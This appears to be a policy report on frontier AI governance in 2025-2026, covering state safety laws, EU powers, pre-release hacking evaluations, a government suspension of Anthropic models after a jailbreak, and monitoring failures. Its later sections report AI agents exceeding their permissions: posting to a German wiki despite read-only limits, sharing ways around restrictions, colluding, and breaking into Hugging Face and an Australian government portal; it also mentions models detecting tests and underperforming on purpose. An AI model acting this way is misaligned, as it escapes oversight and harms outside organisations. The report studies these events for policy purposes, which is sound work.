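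The American fines are unlikely to change a large company's plans. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Embarrassment and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents than the American fines, but both depend on the public finding out about violations.

### Whether anyone can stop a model

Neither state law forbids a developer to train, use or release a dangerous model. A company that releases one breaks these laws only if it had promised not to, or if it misleads people about the danger. People hurt by the model could sue under ordinary liability law.

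The EU's AI Act sets no level of danger at which a general-purpose model becomes illegal, and companies do not need permission to release one. But since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission has had the power to intervene after a model is released. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures available from that date.

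Under the Act, the Commission first asks the company for documents, and supplying false or incomplete information can lead to a fine. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, using its own staff or independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to the 3 percent maximum.

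This is a form of halt order, but it covers only the European market and doesn't stop a company from training the model, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission may struggle to use these powers well. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that the AI Office had skilled staff but far too few of them. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and noted that UK AISI, which had no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading researchers by paying much more and hiring faster. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold so that officials could concentrate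 on the most advanced models.

### Illinois and the search for auditors

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a bipartisan bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. It copies most of California's law, uses New York's 72-hour deadline and fines, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than the other states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

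According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

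This should make it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it skipped. But an audit of compliance is different from an independent assessment of the model. If a developer meets a low standard set by its own framework, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. An auditor who thinks the standard is too low may recommend a better one, but the law does not require the developer to adopt it.

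Qualified auditors are also scarce. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the profession has hardly begun to develop such standards for AI. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 included yearly audits, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection postponed them until 2030 to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature then removed the audits from the bill.

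Two other California bills from 2025 were meant to build that industry. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would let the state designate private organisations to certify that developers manage their risks properly. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have weakened lawsuits, which are among the few consequences careless developers now face. Private certifiers competing for clients might also have lowered their standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor. Neither bill became law in 2025, and in July 2026 California still required no independent audits, according to Davis Wright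 Tremaine.

Connecticut chose something narrower. Tam describes its law as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

### The objection to differing state laws

AI companies and the Trump administration object that developers can't reasonably follow different rules in every state. Each new law brings its own forms and deadlines, and critics of SB 1047 had already argued that the costs of compliance fall hardest on small companies. The laws also raise a democratic objection, because legislators in Sacramento make rules for companies and customers who can't vote them out. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

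For frontier safety, however, the differences have so far been modest. Levi and colleagues describe "an emerging patchwork", but DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard emerging, because the three laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* likewise says New York's amendment may make compliance in several states easier. A developer can follow all three laws by writing one framework, reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. It must still file with different agencies and check small variations, which specialists can get wrong. Levi and colleagues, for example, give New York's threshold for catastrophic harm as 100 people, although the amended act says 50.

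The claim about start-ups is weak for the frontier laws because their most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is more persuasive for AI laws in general, since state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from hiring to fake images, and many would apply to small businesses. The frontier laws could also diverge, because New York's new office can write its own rules and California must consider every year whether to change its definitions.

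In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

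The vote is weaker evidence that senators oppose preemption than is often claimed, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that he had lost. The moratorium was also an unusual kind of preemption, because it would have suspended state laws without putting any federal rules in their place. Some senators who voted against it were willing to displace state laws in exchange for a federal standard. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed that December.

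President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that called state regulation a patchwork of 50 regimes. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and in 2025 there was no federal statute on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with.

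States kept passing AI laws despite the threats. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, making it the first major state AI law to pass in the face of the order, according to IAPP. Illinois followed in July 2026. The order may still have influenced the laws' content, because Hochul was negotiating the weaker version of RAISE at the time, but California had set that pattern before the order.

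Companies also began spending money on elections. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national policy, and the first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial funding was at least a hundred times the largest fine that SB 53 allows for a single violation, so its backers were probably less worried about the cost of the disclosure laws than about what legislators might pass next.

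Supporters of the state laws reply that these laws would not be needed if Congress had acted. In his signing statement for SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, Newsom defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". None of the federal bills for audits or tests had become law by late November 2026, which supports his point. The objection will become stronger if Congress passes a serious law, and the debate over the federal bills now includes the terms on which such a law would displace the states' laws.

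The state laws already offer a way to reduce duplication without preemption. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that follows the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule, although New York still requires a copy of each report. SB 53 also limits the patchwork within California by cancelling any rules on catastrophic AI risk that cities and counties have adopted for frontier developers since the start of 2025.

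## Early 2026: testing models before release

The disclosure laws of 2025 let each developer choose its own tests, so how well they protect the public depends on how well those tests reveal danger. By the spring of 2026, models' skill at hacking had become dangerous enough to affect releases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off general sale for this reason. Dean Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* acknowledges that some people doubted the model was so dangerous. But JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to repair important software, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the model.

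### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who might do harm and what the model would do for them. In one of UK AISI's scenarios, an attacker has already got into a company's network and directs a model to take over the rest of it.

Researchers then build tasks that resemble the scenario. The simplest hacking tasks are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones",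 a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with initial reconnaissance. UK AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to gain full control.

The next stage, elicitation, is to bring out the model's best performance, since a poor prompt, poor tools or too little time can hide an ability. UK AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

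Someone must then compare the score with a threshold and decide what to do. A developer should already have set the threshold and chosen its response in its safety framework. UK AISI published its scores without naming a level at which a model would be too dangerous to release, and it has no power to block a release. Setting the threshold is the hardest stage to get right, because nobody knows how much real damage a model could do if it finishes a simulated attack in, say, half of all attempts.

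A long task can also make a small improvement look like a large one. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model that got each step right 96.3 percent of the time would finish about 30 percent of its attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4 percent of the time would finish about 60 percent. A developer that waits for complete attacks before it acts may therefore have little warning. The average number of steps completed would show progress earlier because it also counts steps completed in failed attempts.

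### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do so, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 percent to about 65 percent. A model with a true success rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 65 percent would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely.

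| Successes | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27 to 33% |

The April and May results overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37 percent of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take 4.2 billion tokens per version.

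The newer version is probably better. The stronger evidence for this is that it completed UK AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

How much the exact success rate matters depends on how many times an attacker can try. With a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 7 percent, five attempts would give a 30 percent chance. But against a real company, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the later attempts.

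### Behaviour too rare for a test to find

Some dangers concern what a model does unprompted, such as getting around a security control, and a developer may want to know about them even if they are very rare. If the behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A test of 1,000 runs has a 63 percent chance, and a 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no incident, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

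A behaviour that is hard to detect in a laboratory can still matter after release. A model that does a million tasks a day would show a 1-in-1,000 behaviour about a thousand times a day. To find a 1-in-1,000,000 behaviour before release with the same confidence, testers would need around 3 million runs, and those would help only if they resembled real use. Repeating one task 3,000 times shows how a model handles that task, but the behaviour may depend on a situation nobody thought to test. Developers therefore also need to monitor models in use, although monitoring can find rare problems only after people are exposed to them.

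### Why a low score may be wrong

UK AISI's own work shows how much testing conditions can hide a model's ability. It tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it at a given success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To compare models over several years, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what the best models can do. With that cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and without it, GPT-5.5 always solved all six.

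Those six tasks are too few and too easy to show where the newest models begin to fail. The longest takes a person about 12 hours, and most of the suite's task lengths are expert estimates, not measured times. Even so, the trend is clear enough to concern legislators. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. If a legislature writes a specific test into a statute, models could improve enough to make it useless before the law takes effect.

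The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The later version succeeded, which also shows that testing each named model once is not enough, because a developer can improve a model considerably without changing its name.

The simulations can also exaggerate danger. They have no security staff watching for intruders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and is building tests with active defences.

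Researchers and developers have reported since 2025 that advanced models can often distinguish test scenarios from ordinary use, and that some remark on this in their written reasoning. If a model behaves more cautiously in scenarios that look artificial, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. A model could also deliberately underperform in a test of ability. Researchers have induced this in experiments, but there is much less evidence that it has distorted real evaluations. Making tests more realistic and comparing their results with records of actual use would reduce the problem.

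### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the US government's main response to these models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Officials help choose those partners.

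Developers may refuse, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement for permission before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and that a later one allowed 90 days. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order compelled companies to hand over test results but gave officials no access to the models.

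The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review period is too short. The definition depends only on cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help design a biological virus but was bad at hacking. Thirty days is probably enough to repeat a 32-step cyberattack many times, but if officials later extended the review to biology, it would probably be too short for a long laboratory trial with volunteers.

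One of the order's final clauses also preserves the authority that government departments already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used some of that authority to take a model off the market.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both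 models for everyone.

The Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a particular company that it needs an export licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. These powers let the department stop a model without any law on AI safety, but only by regulating who used it. A rule about foreign users would not normally prevent an American from misusing the model.

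The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also says that researchers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, but the government did not publish evidence against them.

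Comparing a jailbroken model with what is already available is a sensible way to judge how much danger the jailbreak adds. But officials deciding on releases would also need a fixed limit, because if they compared each new model only with those already on sale, every release would raise the level of danger they accepted in the next.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is too vague for another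 developer to follow.

Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. But when the government acted, nobody had agreed on a scale or on the score that should lead to a recall.

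The government treated OpenAI more mildly than Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The company released the model publicly on 9 July. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models.

### A framework that nobody can read

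Officials previewed the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August. The White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret and voluntary rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

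The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. Neither reason applies to the length of a review or a developer's right to challenge the result.

Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the framework early. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the framework exempts models with published weights for now, but that officials said they might extend it to cover such models. If they do, small developers would have to comply with rules their larger competitors had seen months earlier.

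CAISI is the body best placed to explain the results to the public, but according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. Its name was recently changed to include "Super Intelligence". Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

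### The objection to government discretion

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive can now remove almost any model from the market without a specific statute, a threshold, published reasons or an appeal. A president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that its maker was uncooperative or its answers were "too woke". The danger exists whoever holds office, since a later administration could use the same power against a company it accused of spreading misinformation.

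The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. When a different department suspended Anthropic's models in June, outsiders could not rule out that the dispute had played a part, because the government had not published its reasons. No public evidence shows that it did, and the request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about hacking.

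In October Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and member of the president's AI task force, explicitly threatened to use export controls and other powers if AI companies failed to cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026) adds in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. Cato says such threats may be "jawboning", in which officials use the prospect of punishment to extract agreements they call voluntary.

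A company can go to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's label, so Cato goes too far in claiming otherwise. But export controls are unusually hard to challenge. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company would have to rely on narrower arguments, such as a violation of its constitutional rights. It would also need some idea of why the government had acted.

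Ball opposed a licensing agency in April, before these events. He argued that general-purpose AI poses too many kinds of risk for a single agency to handle, that the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. He preferred national disclosure rules, specialised government tests and private organisations that check developers' safety claims. Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* that Ball has since joined OpenAI.

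His first argument is weaker against a law that covers only a few catastrophic risks. The other two apply at least as strongly to what the government did that summer without a licensing law. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes developers complying with officials who lack statutory authority, partly because they fear what the government might do if they refuse. He expects governments to take more control of AI despite criticism, and proposes dividing that control among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside organisations. Refusing to give an agency a defined power may therefore leave the president exercising power that no statute defines.

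### Confining the power with rules

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release but wants the rules published. Export law offers a precedent. For decades the United States has published its thresholds for controlling encryption and computing hardware, so companies have known which products are covered, but it has kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could name the abilities that trigger a review and use a public measure of computation or capability as a first screen.

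De Mooy would also set a maximum length for each review. If a review ran past that limit, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. Every review would end in one of a fixed set of decisions, from approval to restriction, with a written explanation. Developers could appeal to a different authority, and the public would receive yearly figures on the number of models the government had reviewed, the length of the reviews and their results.

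Of these rules, a deadline for reviews would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Fable was already on sale and the Commerce Department did invoke a specific power. A duty to give reasons and a quick appeal would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have presented its comparison with weaker models to someone other than the officials who had issued the order. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. Several bills before Congress would make review mandatory, and their value as a check on officials depends largely on whether they include these safeguards.

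Even a published threshold would leave officials some discretion, because test results are uncertain. Suppose a law allowed the release only of models that complete UK AISI's simulated attack less than half the time. Both 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10 are compatible with a true rate above or below half. With either result, officials could block the model if the developer had to prove that the rate was below half, but not if officials had to prove that it was at least half. The statute would have to say who bears the burden of proof, and it could also require more attempts. A model that succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts would pass under either rule.

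## 2025 to September 2026: threats found in use, and how late

Monitoring what customers do with a model, and what the model does when it works alone, reveals dangers that pre-release tests miss. Between 2025 and September 2026, such monitoring uncovered a spying operation, a user who later committed a mass shooting, and AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Some discoveries came weeks after the event, and in some cases a developer knew and didn't tell the people affected.

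### How companies screen their customers

Screening usually starts with software that scans conversations and flags accounts that seem to break the company's rules. Staff then read the flagged conversations and can dismiss the flag, close the account or recommend calling the police. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*, OpenAI said that a message may look harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Finding such patterns requires following each account over time and keeping more private conversations under review.

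In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case in which screening had partly worked. It had noticed suspicious use of its coding tool in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved and warned the organisations under attack. No American law required it to look for the attack. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said had used Claude against about thirty targets and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the operators had hidden the purpose of that work from the model. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published no technical evidence they could use to check its account. If the account is accurate, the screening stopped the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

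### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier.

The main facts after that are not in dispute. OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that she opened a second account, which the company discovered only later. Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities when OpenAI banned the first account.

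The parties dispute who made the decision, and why. Victims' families filed the first lawsuits in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. They allege that an internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended sending them to the police, but company leaders vetoed this. The September plaintiffs say the decision was made by Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, blaming Altman and other leaders based on what OpenAI whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which cites the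 Guardian's reporting. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

In its defence, OpenAI says it saw no "credible and imminent planning", the standard it then used for calling the police. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026), a company vice-president made the same point in a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon. The families say OpenAI's own staff had described a "credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people". Both descriptions could be right, because a threat can be specific long before it is imminent. If the standard required an attack to be close, OpenAI could have applied it correctly in June 2025 and still not warned the police of a shooting that happened the following February.

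The plaintiffs will also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds to intervene based on some chats, and they might have visited once and closed the file.

### A duty to warn

The Canadian government demanded safety changes from OpenAI in February, and the company committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats. British Columbia is asking the court for damages and for an order that OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could amount to a duty to warn, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

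In the best-known American precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude that a patient is seriously dangerous, or if by the standards of their profession they should have. Extending that duty to a chatbot company would be a big step, because a therapist is trained to judge danger and knows each patient, while OpenAI has never met its users. Europe's Digital Services Act is broader and requires hosting services to inform the police promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

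The European rule depends on what a company already knows, so a company can avoid the duty by having its staff read fewer conversations. Lawmakers could close that gap by making companies screen every user, but this would raise the privacy objections that stopped mandatory scanning for child abuse images and produce an enormous number of false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is planning serious violence. Suppose also that the screen catches every one of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everybody else:

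True alarms = 1,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,200

False alarms = 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

Even with a screen better than any real one, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. A law that made the company forward every alarm would send the police after roughly a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one, and officers would soon ignore the reports. A screen with a tenth as many errors would still flag a hundred innocent people for each dangerous one.

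Human review greatly reduces the number of false reports. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, 1.2 million alarms take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. A company with more than a billion users can afford that. If the reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the real ones, the police receive about 13,000 reports, of which 1,080, or one in twelve, are genuine. That number is manageable when spread across many countries. The reviewers would also dismiss 120 people who really were dangerous.

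A duty to call the police therefore makes much more sense after human review than before it. This also limits how far false alarms can excuse OpenAI. If the plaintiffs are right, the Tumbler Ridge account had passed both stages, and the company's own reviewers had judged it one of the few worth reporting.

If a company can be fined for missing a threat but never for reporting an innocent person, it will report far too many people, much as critics feared that Germany's NetzDG would make social networks delete lawful posts. A law could reduce this problem by covering only specific and credible threats and by protecting reviewers who make honest mistakes. It would probably have to drop the requirement that an attack be imminent, because OpenAI relied on that condition.

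### What AI agents did in 2026, and who noticed

Most of the evidence of what AI agents do is in the developer's records, but someone else often noticed the threat first.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When the victim, state or public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches of three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced them | By 30 July | Public on 30 July |
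| German programming wiki (OpenAI) | May to July | A site moderator, on 2 June | Probably by 21 June | Public on 4 September; the EU had a report by 7 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | Agency told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | First signs in late May; full link on 20 July | Public on 21 July |

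In the German case, OpenAI had given agents timed research tasks on the web and allowed them to read pages but not to write. Without breaking in, the agents found a way to post on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned site for programmers, and used it to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months. A moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

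On 21 June, visitors from 13 internet addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the wiki, and the next day the number of posts fell sharply, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group that investigated the site, inferred that OpenAI had found out about the posts and stepped in. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Reuters reported that company officials had known about it for weeks before the story broke, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

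If the inference is right, OpenAI knew that its agents were colluding on an outside website almost three weeks before a different group of its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had seen the wiki case as a research finding, like others it had already published, rather than a security incident. Judged by the harm alone, that was reasonable, since the main victim was a moderator who spent weeks cleaning up. But it meant outsiders did not hear about a pattern of behaviour that soon led to something more serious.

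Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards but did not intend them to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unapproved message between agents to 12 May and the first unapproved internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal system. The leaders responsible did not understand how far the agents had been cooperating, and they had the system rebuilt and let the tests resume. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

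OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was running on many training runs but not on these tests, which was a more basic failure than any weakness in the software. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate may be generous because OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident.

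### Eighty-four days in Australia

In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in on 18 June, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (The June date is American and the September date Australian; on Australian dates alone the gap is 83 days.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. So the company apparently did not know about the break-in for about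 55 days, then knew for another 29 days before telling the agency.

The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on the 19th, nine days after the email. Officials rated the impact as low. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A victim may well support a duty to tell it about a breach but resist a separate duty to tell the public.

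Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that Altman had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough. The Insider nevertheless reported in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027.

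### How much is still missing

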